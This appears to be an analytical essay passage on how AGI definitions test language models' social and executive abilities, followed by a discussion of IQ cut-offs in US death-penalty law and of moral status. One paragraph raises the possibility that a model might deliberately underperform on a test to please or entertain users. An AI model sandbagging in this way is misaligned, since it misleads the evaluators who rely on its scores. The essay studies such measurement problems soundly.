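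| Two-back: false alarms to ordinary letters | 7% | 33% | 42% |

The comparison has two big limitations. Hou and colleagues didn't test closed models such as GPT-5, so the figures may not represent the most capable systems. They also didn't give people the text versions, so a gap in scores may come from the change of format rather than a difference between people and models.

On the false-belief stories, only two of the nine large models scored below the human average. Across the whole group of models, average accuracy ranged from 78% to 88% depending on how the researchers presented the stories, and the number of models that answered all 14 main questions correctly ranged from 16 to 34. So some models appeared to have mastered false beliefs only with certain presentations. Hou and colleagues reused the stories from Strachan and colleagues and didn't check whether the models had seen them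 in training.

In another test, the models answered questions with up to seven levels of thoughts about thoughts. Their accuracy fell less steeply than people's as the levels increased. Comparisons with control questions gave inconsistent results at different levels, so Hou and colleagues don't conclude that the models have a superhuman grasp of other minds.

Nearly all these tests ask for a prediction or an explanation, but social life also requires people to act on what they have worked out. If Ana thinks a meeting is in room 4 and it has moved to room 6, a colleague could pass a false-belief test by predicting that she will go to room 4, yet not help her by telling her about the move. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but struggled to work out what to do about it. Both models are now old, but a newer model's high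 score on belief questions wouldn't show that it had overcome this problem.

### Conflict without time pressure

A text-only model can't see the coloured ink of the usual Stroop task, so Hou and colleagues gave it a word with a colour label and asked it to report the label. If the word "red" had the label "blue", for instance, the correct answer was "blue".

The models were right 93% of the time when the word and label matched, but 56% of the time when the two conflicted. People doing the original task were right on 93% of the conflicting items. The models answered with the word itself on 38% of those items, compared with 4% for people.

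The large models did much better. Conflict raised their error rate by an average of only 4 percentage points more than it raised people's, and with nine models that difference could easily be due to chance.

The text version may not test inhibition, however. In the original, people have to suppress the habit of reading a word in order to name its colour. In the text version, the test-taker reads both the word and the label and has to report the right one, which is more like looking up an entry in a table. A model that answers wrongly may have trouble suppressing a habit, or it may have failed to identify whether the question was about the word or the label.

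The text version also has no reaction times, which the 2025 definition uses for its Stroop threshold. A model that took the same time on every item would have a Stroop effect of zero. Unless the examiner also counted errors, it would meet the threshold even if it named the wrong colour 40% of the time.

Some researchers measure interference inside the model instead of counting errors. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) examines prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning, for example in a glossary or the rules of a game, and measures how the word's usual meaning affects the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. In four small models, with one to two billion parameters, the usual meaning interfered in 71% to 95% of cases. Interference was greatest when the new meaning was arbitrary. Probabilities are a more sensitive measure than errors because a model can give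 the right answer and still come close to giving the wrong one.

The flanker task shows how an average score can hide a specific weakness. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports on a version with letters, in which the test-taker presses one key if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. In XXCXX, all the letters match the same key, while in BBCBB the middle letter matches one key and its neighbours match the other. The models were almost perfect on the first kind of row but only 40% to 60% correct on the second, well below people.

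Guessing between the two keys would get 50% right. A model that always followed the outer letters would get every BBCBB row wrong, so these models seem to have followed the middle letter on some rows and the outer letters on others. Their near-perfect results on the easy rows don't show that they understood the task, because a model can get all of those right by reading only the outer letters.

In the go/no-go task, the nine large models never responded when they should have held back, but people did so 21% of the time. People have to respond quickly, so they build up a rhythm and then have to interrupt it. The text version has no deadline and therefore no rhythm to interrupt, so the result doesn't mean that the models have better self-control.

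### Card sorting

In May 2025, Hao, Alexandre and Yu reported in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* that models that can read images had reached human level at card sorting. Five months later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for the same test. Both results could be right. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires fewer than 15 errors, and some people make more than that, so a model could perform at human level on this test and still not meet the definition.

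A good score would also be hard to interpret, because psychologists have described the test in print for decades. As the previous section explained, someone who doesn't know that the rule will change makes 8.5 errors on average, even with perfect reasoning. A model that has read that the rule changes after ten correct sorts in a row would still make one error on average while finding the first rule. But after each ten correct sorts, it could drop the old rule without first making an error, and it would have an even chance of picking the new one. Over five changes this adds 2.5 errors on average, for a total of 3.5.

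The model has more than halved its errors without becoming more flexible. An evaluator could enforce the 2025 definition's ban on memorising the test by varying the number of correct sorts before each change of sorting rule, or by sometimes leaving the sorting rule unchanged.

### N-back with the letters in view

Psychologists use n-back to test working memory because each letter disappears before the next one arrives. A language model usually gets the whole sequence as text, and the earlier letters stay in its context. In one item from Hou and colleagues, "1:G 2:V 3:g", the model should report a match because the third letter is the same as the first. A person with a printed list could solve this by looking two places back.

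The models did worse than people, even though the test should have been easy for them because the letters were in view and they didn't have to remember anything. They reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7% for people, and this gap was no smaller among the largest models. Excluding the 16 of 54 models that gave nearly the same answer every time reduced the gap only slightly.

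An earlier study concluded from GPT-3.5's poor results on two-back and three-back that the model had a limited working memory. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) proposes that the models may instead be doing the wrong task. In the sequence K, T, T, K, T, for example, a model that compares each letter with the one just before it would report a match at the third letter, but the correct two-back answer is the fifth, which matches the letter two places earlier.

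| Position | Letter | Correct for two-back | Correct for one-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | T | No match | Match |
| 4 | K | No match | No match |
| 5 | T | Match | No match |

A model that compares each letter with the one just before it gets only one of these three right when the test is scored as two-back. The model is doing one-back perfectly, but an examiner might conclude that it can't remember two letters.

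Weak models' errors fitted this pattern, even though the researchers had given them detailed instructions and demonstrations. Mid-level models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start correctly but drift towards a different task as their errors accumulated. This may be partly because a model's earlier answers stay in its context, where the wrong ones can act as bad examples.

The errors that Hou and colleagues found don't all seem to come from models doing a different n-back task, such as one-back instead of two-back. Psychologists often include lures in two-back tests, such as letters that match one or three places back. A model doing one-back or three-back would accept the corresponding lures, but it should reject most other non-matching letters. The 2026 models often accepted those too. Some may have lost track of which position to check, and others may just have favoured the answer "match".

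The three models that could reason in writing before answering did much better than the other 51, which had to answer immediately. Only these three distinguished true matches from lures better than people did, and among the models that passed a basic check, only they reached 80% accuracy (counting matches and non-matches equally). None was very large, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The most obvious explanation is that writing "the letter two places back was G" before answering makes a model less likely to check the wrong place. If so, low scores among the other models are partly due to their not being allowed to write out their reasoning.

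An evaluator could make n-back more like the human test by deleting each letter from the context before presenting the next. A model with no other way to store information would then have to guess. If a model could keep notes, its score would depend on how well it kept them, which is useful to know but isn't what n-back measures in people.

### The Kaggle contest

When Burnell and colleagues invited outsiders to write new tests, they offered $10,000 apiece to the top two entries in each of five categories and $25,000 apiece to the four best overall. Participants had a month, from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

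Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the entries for executive functions. It won a prize in that category, according to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by its co-designer, who writes as zxsimon. In the farm games, a player who needs resources can gather some each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The target changes partway through, and the player may need to switch strategy. In the battle games, the player has three creatures and must learn by trial and error which does well against which opponent. In some versions, the pattern then reverses.

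These games resemble card sorting but are less familiar, so a model is less likely to have memorised the solution. They also show how a player fails. In one farming game, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It described this as a critical mistake, but then decided it had to finish what it had started. In a battle game, Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking the alternatives. The pattern reversed at about the time the model committed, and the model then kept making bad trades without looking for a better match.

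zxsimon suggests that Qwen lacked the working memory to hold on to what had worked and the flexibility to adapt. The second part is plausible. The first is less so, because the record of the game stayed in the model's prompt and grew with every turn. Its problem seems to have been with using the record rather than keeping it.

The human baseline for Turn Bench was five people, who all found the games trivial. That is encouraging, but it is far from the representative sample that the DeepMind framework requires. Even if all five had won every game, as few as 55% of adults might be able to do so. Five people are also too few to estimate a useful median, let alone a 99th percentile.

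Validity is another gap, as zxsimon admits. Turn Bench doesn't closely match any real task, and its designers didn't show that scores stay stable when the prompt changes. A prize is therefore evidence that the judges liked the design, but not that the games measure executive function.

In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, Lothian (2026) describes another entry for executive functions, a benchmark based on optimisation. He was concerned that general benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching a pattern from its training data. Tests with a calculable best answer don't need human judges, but finding a model's percentile still requires human test-takers.

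nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one of the overall prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints by online commenters that another winning entry was obviously written by AI, but it doesn't name the entry or give any evidence.

### Four explanations of a score

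A high or low score on any of these tests might reflect the ability itself, memorised items, a shortcut, or behaviour that the developer trained into the model. An evaluator can distinguish them by changing one feature of the test and seeing what happens to the score:

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The ability itself | Story, format and setting | The score stays about the same, allowing for difficulty |
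| Memorised items | Use new stories that are equally hard for people | A high score falls |
| A shortcut | Make the shortcut lead to the wrong answer | A high score falls on those items |
| Trained behaviour | Test the same model before and after the training | The score changes even though the items don't |

Memorisation is especially hard to rule out when a developer keeps updating a model. Hu and colleagues compare this to learning multiplication by adding each missed problem to a table of answers, which reduces mistakes without teaching the learner to multiply. Similarly, a developer might train a model on Ullman's transparent-bag problem after he publishes it, and the model would then pass without understanding transparent boxes or windows any better. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same while researchers study them, but this leaves out many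 of the most capable models, which are closed.

A shortcut can work even on a new story. In one of their examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model might correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because people usually keep forks there. If Anne instead leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, the same shortcut gives the wrong answer. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of story, a model that relied on this shortcut would score 50%.

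People use shortcuts too, and an evaluator may care only whether the model correctly predicts where Anne will look, not how it got the answer. That evaluator should still include the bedroom version, because a shortcut can fail when the pattern it relies on no longer holds.

Trained behaviour matters most for deception and persuasion, which Burnell and colleagues list as social skills. Developers may train models to refuse requests to deceive people. Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of a bluffing game, refuses to bluff in 30 of them, and succeeds in 56 of the other 70. If refusals count as failures, it scores 56%. If refusals are excluded, it scores 80%. If the human median is 65%, the model is below the median by the first method and above it by the second.

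Neither number is clearly right. In the first, a refusal to bluff counts as a lack of skill, although in Burnell and colleagues' terms it is a propensity. A developer could therefore raise a model's social cognition score by making it more willing to lie. The second number is too high if the model refused the hardest rounds. The evaluator could report the refusals separately and ask the developer to run the same game on a version of the model without the safety training.

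Training can also raise scores. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study comparing 11 models with children aged seven to ten, in which models trained to follow instructions could outperform the children. The 2023 study suggests that this training rewards cooperative communication, which might encourage a model to consider what the other person means.

### Lacking an ability or not showing it

A cautious model can look like one that can't make an inference. In the story about the curtains, a model might say that it can't tell whether the friend knew they were new. It may have failed to infer that she didn't know, or it may have inferred this but avoided stating something the story leaves open. An examiner could ask whether the friend probably knew, and include some stories in which she clearly did. A model that was merely cautious would get both kinds of story right, while one that couldn't make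 the inference would do no better than guessing.

The results on confidence include a clear case of a model failing to show an ability it has. Hou and colleagues asked models general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, then asked how confident they were in their answers. They measured how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.71 and the models scored 0.57.

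The researchers then looked at the probabilities the models had assigned to the two answers before they chose one. In the 41 models with enough usable questions, these probabilities scored 0.76, but stated confidence scored only 0.57 on the same questions. The probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be right, but the models' stated confidence mostly didn't reflect it. This test measures metacognition, but a social or executive-function test could also miss information that a model has but doesn't report.

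Testing behaviour instead of reports doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another of the tests, models classified strings of letters and then bet low or high on each answer. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 classified 87% correctly but bet low every time, and 37 of the 54 models never varied their bets. When Hou and colleagues changed which letter stood for which bet, many models kept choosing the same letter, so the constant bets mostly reflected a preference for one letter.

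zxsimon raises the further possibility that a model might deliberately play badly, perhaps because its training has taught it to please or entertain the user. He doesn't offer evidence that this happened in Turn Bench. But his suggestion of testing a model with many different prompts, and reporting the range of its results, would help with innocent causes of underperformance too. The best result in that range would be a better estimate of what the model can do, and the average a better estimate of what a user will get.

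### Do models fail as low-scoring people do?

Some of the models' failures resemble human ones. People also finish projects they should abandon, and the woman in the previous section who pressed the key for every familiar letter would have made many false alarms on n-back. But a model and a person can get the same score for different reasons, and the patterns of errors suggest that this often happens.

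Repeating digits is a good example. The models repeated nine digits in order with 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for people. When asked to repeat just three digits backwards, they managed 61% and people 96%. It would be very strange to meet someone who could repeat a nine-digit number but had trouble reversing 4, 7, 2. The digits stayed in the models' context, so the forward test was mostly copying. (These are averages over many models, and the difference between forward and backward accuracy was smaller in the large ones.)

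On the Stroop task, the models made more errors than people, and the kinds of errors differed too. When the word and colour conflicted, about 84% of the models' errors were giving the word instead of the colour, compared with 56% of people's.

Scores on different tests also correlate differently in models than in people. People who do well on digit span tend to do somewhat better on n-back, with a correlation of 0.32 in a sample of 345. Among the 54 models, the correlation was 0.08. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tests into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and checked whether a model's results on some tests in a group helped predict its results on the others. The improvement in prediction was small and uncertain, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. For these models, then, a low Stroop score isn't good evidence of a general weakness in cognitive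 control, but the data are too uncertain to show that models lack such groups of abilities.

These results compare models with average people. Someone who scores very low on the Stroop task might also give the word instead of the ink color nearly every time, and an average would hide that. So models could resemble low-scoring people, but the evidence gives little reason to assume they do.

To find out whether models and people fail for the same reason, researchers could compare models and people who had the same total score on the same text version of a test. Hou and colleagues published their materials partly so that others can add new models, and researchers could also use them to test people. If both groups failed for the same reason, they should miss the same items and choose the same wrong answers, including on a second set of stories that neither had seen.

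They should also benefit from the same help. Suppose 50 adults and 20 models all get about 60% on two-back. The researchers could give some of the adults a printed list of the letters, which the models already have. If most of those adults then got nearly everything right, they had been failing because they forgot the letters, which can't be why the models failed. The researchers could also remind everyone before each letter to compare it with the one two places back. If the reminder raised the models' scores but not those of the adults without a list, the models had lost track of the task and the adults hadn't.

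## What a low score says about a person

Suppose a woman called Maria takes a card-sorting test and makes 40 errors. Someone who hears about this might conclude that she did badly on the test, that she lacks general intelligence, or even that she matters less than other people. The score shows only that she did badly. The larger conclusions need premises that the score can't supply:

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
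|---|---|
| Maria did badly on this test | The examiner counted the errors correctly |
| Maria lacks general intelligence | The test measures flexibility in people like her, she would get a similar score next month, and nobody can have general intelligence without flexibility |
| Maria has lower moral status | How much a person matters depends on general intelligence |

A being has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a parked car wrongs only the car's owner.

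All the premises in the middle row are doubtful. Card-sorting scores vary between attempts and depend on schooling, and the exclusion argument is a reason to think a person can have general intelligence despite one weak ability. The premise in the last row is a moral claim, so testing Maria further could not confirm or refute it.

### How clinicians use low scores

Clinicians do have a diagnosis for people with very limited intellectual abilities, which is intellectual disability. It requires more than a low score. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court summarised the three criteria that the medical community uses:

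- Intellectual functioning well below average. This usually means an IQ of about 70 or less, which is two standard deviations below the average of 100.
- Limited adaptive functioning, which is how well a person manages the practical, social and conceptual demands of daily life.
- Onset during development. An adult who loses abilities after a stroke would get a different diagnosis.

Two American organisations publish the main manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (current edition DSM-5-TR, 2022), and the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) publishes the other. The AAIDD's 1992 manual listed ten areas of adaptive skill, including communication, self-care, work, and health and safety, and required limitations in at least two. It also required onset before age 18, and Alabama's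 courts still use that age limit.

To assess adaptive functioning, a clinician might ask Maria's sister whether Maria pays her bills, and look at her school reports and work history. If Maria has an IQ of 68 but holds down a job and runs a household without much help, she probably doesn't meet the criteria for intellectual disability. Someone with an IQ above 70, on the other hand, may have so much trouble with daily life that she functions like people with lower scores. Psychiatrists who follow DSM-5-TR therefore don't diagnose intellectual disability from IQ alone.

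Adaptive functioning also depends on where a person lives. In *Hall*, the U.S. Supreme Court referred to a person's ability to adapt to "his social and cultural environment". The Kpelle farmers who couldn't find a third way to sort the cards were managing well in their own environment, so they wouldn't have met the criterion of impaired adaptive functioning, whatever their scores.

A low score on a social or executive-function test can help explain why someone is struggling, but it isn't a criterion for intellectual disability. If Maria keeps losing jobs, for example, a clinician might want to know whether she forgets instructions or misreads her colleagues.

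### A cut-off with a life at stake

American death-penalty law shows what can happen when an official must turn a test score into a yes-or-no decision. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Constitution forbids. The judges reasoned that such people are less blameworthy because they have more difficulty learning from mistakes, controlling impulses and understanding other people's reactions. Psychologists would class many of these difficulties under executive function and social cognition. The judges also thought that the threat of execution was less likely to deter people with these difficulties, and that they were more likely to confess to crimes they hadn't committed.

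The case also showed how far experts can disagree. A psychologist who tested Daryl Atkins measured his IQ at 59 and judged him mildly disabled. The state's expert, who gave him no intelligence test, thought his intelligence was at least average.

The judges mostly left the states to decide who counts as intellectually disabled. Florida set a cut-off at an IQ of 70, and its courts wouldn't hear other evidence from a prisoner who scored higher. Freddie Lee Hall scored 71, but teachers had described him as intellectually disabled in his school records, and his siblings remembered that he was slow to walk and talk. In 2014, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's rule by five votes to four. The majority said that Hall "may or may not" have an intellectual disability, but that he must have the chance to present his evidence, as an extract in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal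 Case Compendium* shows.

Their main reason was measurement error. A person's true score, in the statistical sense, is the average she would get over many independent attempts at the test. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between one result and the true score:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so a test with a reliability of 0.96 has a standard error of 15 × √(1 − 0.96), or 3 points. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, scored 72 on a test with that standard error. The 68% confidence interval for his score is one standard error either side, or 69 to 75, and the 95% interval is two standard errors either side, or 66 to 78.

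If the errors follow a bell curve centred on 72, there is about a 25% chance that Smith's true score is 70 or below. That calculation doesn't account for how common different scores are. Far more people have true scores in the mid-70s than in the high 60s, so if someone picked at random from the population scored 72, the chance would be about 14%.

IQ tests are much more precise than the social and executive tests in the AGI debate. With a reliability of 0.65, the Eyes test would have a standard error of about 9 points on the IQ scale. If judges can't rely on a single IQ score near the cut-off, a single Eyes test score is a much worse basis for any decision about a person.

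In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a prisoner's IQ score of 74. The score's margin of error extended below 70, so the Texas court had to go on to consider his adaptive functioning.

### Five scores and no rule

Hall and Moore had both taken several tests, but neither ruling explained how to combine the results. Smith's case seemed likely to settle this. An Alabama court sentenced him to death for a 1997 murder. His five IQ scores were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires a prisoner to show that he probably has an IQ of 70 or below and significant adaptive deficits, both beginning before he was 18.

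A federal judge called it a close case but found Smith intellectually disabled after looking at his schooling, relationships and attempts to live independently. An appeals court agreed. In November 2024, in its first *Hamm v. Smith* ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because it was unclear whether the appeals judges had relied entirely on the lower end of the range around Smith's lowest score or had considered all the evidence together. The appeals judges replied that they had considered all the evidence.

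The U.S. Supreme Court then agreed to decide how courts should treat multiple scores, and heard arguments in December 2025. But it dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), without answering the question. According to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026), the vote was five to four, and the dismissal leaves in place the ruling that protects Smith from execution.

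The disagreement about method matters because different calculations give different answers. In the table below, the ranges for the average and the composites are 95% intervals, assuming each test has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent.

| Method | Smith's result | Includes 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score, with one standard error | 69 to 75 | Yes |
| Median | 74 | No |
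| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Average | 74.6 (71.9 to 77.3) | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 (70.7 to 76.3) | No |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 (69.4 to 75.2) | Yes |

A composite score compares someone's combined result with everyone else's combined results. It is lower than Smith's average because scoring in the 70s five times is rarer than doing so once. Some people who get 74 on one test get 85 on the next, and they pull up the distribution that Smith is compared with. The less closely the tests correlate, the more unusual five low scores are. If x̄ is the average score, k the number of tests and r the correlation between them, the composite is:

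composite = 100 − k(100 − x̄) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the main dissent, described the composite as a mathematically rigorous method and thought judges could reject a claim if the interval around the composite score stayed above 70. Whether the tests correlate at 0.8 or 0.9 could determine if Smith's interval stays above 70. None of the three experts who testified had calculated a composite.

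Alito was right that the lower end of one range is a poor estimate. A true score of 69 is less likely than one of 72, and the other four results make it even less likely. He imagined a pupil who takes a test every year and almost always scores between 90 and 100, but once gets 71. It would be absurd to take that one result as the pupil's real level. He also argued that higher scores are usually more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety and lack of effort all lower performance.

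Justice Sonia Sotomayor defended the dismissal, citing the AAIDD's view that if all of a person's scores are near the boundary, the true score may be lower than any of them. The association attributes this to regression to the mean, but that usually implies a higher true score, because an unusually low score is more likely to reflect bad luck than good. The composite calculation does give the association's conclusion some support. More tests also don't remove errors that the tests share, such as a mistake every examiner makes.

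More fundamentally, the two justices disagreed about what Smith had to prove. Alito thought Smith had to prove an IQ of 70 or below, and that details of Smith's life, such as his trouble buying groceries, aren't evidence of his IQ. Sotomayor treated the scores as evidence of a disability, which the majority in *Hall* had called "a condition, not a number". On her view, evidence from daily life can decide a case when the scores are inconclusive. Suppose Smith has a 25% chance of having the condition based on his scores, and his difficulties are four times as common among people who have it as among those who don't. Taking those difficulties into account raises the chance to 57%, which is more likely than not.

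Clinical practice supports Sotomayor, because an IQ score is only an indicator of the ability that clinicians want to assess. But Alito had a good point about consistency. The lower courts admitted that the outcome of Smith's case largely depended on which expert the judge believed, and evidence about daily life can conflict too. Smith's lawyers said he read at a fourth-grade level at the time of the crime, while a later test put him at an eleventh-grade level. A sensible compromise is to use a cut-off to decide who gets a fuller assessment, without letting the score end the inquiry for anyone near the cut-off.

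The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the treatment of multiple scores remains unresolved, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual disability geography and a life or death decision* (2026) says the states will have to work it out. A prisoner could therefore be executed in one state with the same scores that would spare him in another. A prisoner may also be executed even when experts agree that he is ineligible. A month after the dismissal, the justices declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño in Texas. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reports that Texas will probably execute him, although experts for both sides had found him ineligible.

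### A machine threshold with the same safeguards

An evaluator who wanted to treat AGI thresholds as carefully would first report a range. Suppose a theory-of-mind test has 300 questions and a pass mark of 85%, and a model gets 86%. The standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 300), or 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 82% to 90%. Because that interval includes the pass mark, the evaluator should record the result as undecided. She would need about 4,800 questions to be confident that the true score of a model that got 86% was above 85%. Even then, the range would cover only chance in the selection of questions, not the effects of the prompt or memorised answers.

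She also couldn't assume, as Alito did, that the highest score is usually the most accurate. That assumption works when errors lower a score, as a bad night's sleep does for a person, but a model that has memorised the answers scores above its actual ability.

The equivalent of adaptive functioning would be a record of what the system does outside the test. If a model scored just below the passing mark for planning, the evaluator could check whether it had organised real conferences without double-booking the venue. If it passed the test but kept sending out the wrong address in real use, that should count against it. Onset during development has no close equivalent, though an evaluator could check whether a weakness was already there after the original training or appeared when the developer later trained the model to refuse certain requests.

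Even with these changes, the two decisions would follow different rules. A clinician needs several kinds of evidence before concluding that a person has an intellectual disability, while under the 2025 definition, a system that misses a single mark isn't AGI. That rule may be reasonable for a demanding engineering target, but a clinician who followed it would diagnose nearly everyone.

### Cognitive ability and moral status

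The judges in *Atkins* and *Hall* thought that people with intellectual disability were less blameworthy, not that they mattered less. In *Hall*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that executing them violates their "inherent dignity". That dignity doesn't depend on IQ. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status can be so independent of a person's abilities, and if so, why.

On one view, a person's moral status depends on sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure. Maria's toothache matters as much as an equally bad toothache in a professor, since both can suffer. Peter Singer accepts this principle of equal consideration and applies it to animals too. But he also thinks that killing is usually worse when the victim is aware of herself as existing over time and has plans for the future. Some people with profound cognitive disabilities may lack this awareness, and some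 animals, such as chimpanzees, may have it. Singer concludes that killing isn't worse just because the victim is human.

Jeff McMahan also grounds status in individual capacities. He holds that all beings above a certain threshold of self-awareness and rationality are owed the same respect, however clever they are. Below the threshold, how wrong it is to kill a being depends largely on how strong an interest it has in its own future. He argues that a human whose mental capacities have never exceeded a dog's has no higher intrinsic status than the dog, although her family has special reasons to care for her. He also concludes that people should treat animals much better than they do.

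Neither position supports the idea that Maria matters less, because she knows who she is and has plans for next summer, however many card-sorting errors she makes. The same is true of Atkins, Hall and Smith, and of people who would miss a mark on an AGI battery because of deafness, amnesia or difficulty reading faces. The dispute is about people with far more severe disabilities, many of whom couldn't take these tests.

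Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has profound cognitive disabilities, rejects the comparison with animals. She replies, in part, that philosophers who make it often know little about the people they describe. Sesha can't talk, but she loves music and has deep relationships with her family and carers. A test would miss most of this, so a score of zero could reflect the limits of the test. This is a strong reason to be cautious in judging what any particular person can experience, but McMahan could accept it and still hold that capacities determine status.

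Kittay's more fundamental argument is that moral status doesn't depend on a list of capacities. She says every human being is some mother's child, meaning that someone had to care for each of us before we could do anything for ourselves. Carers treat the child as someone who matters, and others can't dismiss the child's worth without also dismissing the worth of that care. Critics object that relationships explain why Sesha's parents owe her something, but not why strangers do, or what protects a child whom nobody loves. Kittay can answer that every child is entitled to such care, even if nobody provides it. But then the entitlement seems to come from the child rather than from an actual relationship, and Kittay would still need to explain what gives the child that entitlement.

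Others base moral status directly on belonging to the human species. This gives every person the same status regardless of ability, in line with most people's views and most declarations of human rights. Singer objects that species is a biological category like race or sex, and that preferring one's own group needs a better justification than belonging to it.

These views have different implications for a machine with a high score. If only humans have full moral status, a perfect AGI Score is irrelevant. If sentience is what matters, a machine has moral status if and only if it can feel, whatever its score. Singer and Agata Sagan took this view in 2009, arguing that a conscious robot would deserve moral consideration. A capacity view like McMahan's might favour high-scoring machines, but only if the score is evidence of self-awareness. It may not be, because language models can answer questions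 about minds in ways that may have little in common with how people do it. On a relational view, much depends on whether people's attachments to machines are the right kind of relationship.

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues claim to measure moral status. Anyone using their tests for that purpose would first have to defend one of these philosophical positions, then show that the tests measure what matters under that position.

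### Can a description do harm?

Many disability scholars think that ability norms do harm even if nobody draws a moral conclusion from them. Lennard Davis traces the modern idea of a "normal" person to nineteenth-century statistics, and points out that several of the field's pioneers were eugenicists. Officials later used intelligence tests to decide whom to confine and sterilise. In 1927, the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people in institutions whom it considered "feeble-minded". On this view, a norm makes a difference look like a defect, and people then overlook causes in the person's surroundings. For example, Maria may be unable to follow a tax form because the form is badly designed.

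An AGI definition could add to this, even if its designers care only about machines. When they describe a well-educated adult's abilities as the components of general intelligence, they also imply something about adults who lack some of those abilities.

Defenders of testing reply that describing a limitation doesn't devalue the person who has it. An optician who says that a man can't read the bottom line of the chart isn't insulting him, and he needs the result to get the right glasses. Low scores can also bring practical help. The psychologist in *Atkins* testified that an IQ of 59 would automatically qualify Atkins for disability income. The judges in *Hall* noted that the definition of intellectual disability also affects education and medical treatment. Without a way to describe such limitations, lawyers would find it much harder to show that a prisoner like Smith should be exempt from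 execution.

Specific descriptions of a person's difficulties are easier to defend than general ones because someone can use them. If Maria's employer knows that she "has trouble when the rules change without warning", he can warn her. Being told that she "lacks general intelligence" gives him nothing to act on and is likely to make him think less of her. Even clinical terms can become insults. The judges in *Atkins* wrote "mentally retarded", but by the time of *Hall*, Congress had replaced the phrase in federal law and the judges wrote "intellectual disability" for the same condition. People who publish AGI scores can avoid some of this harm by naming the tasks a system failed, and by not calling the result a measure of general intelligence when they compare the system with people.
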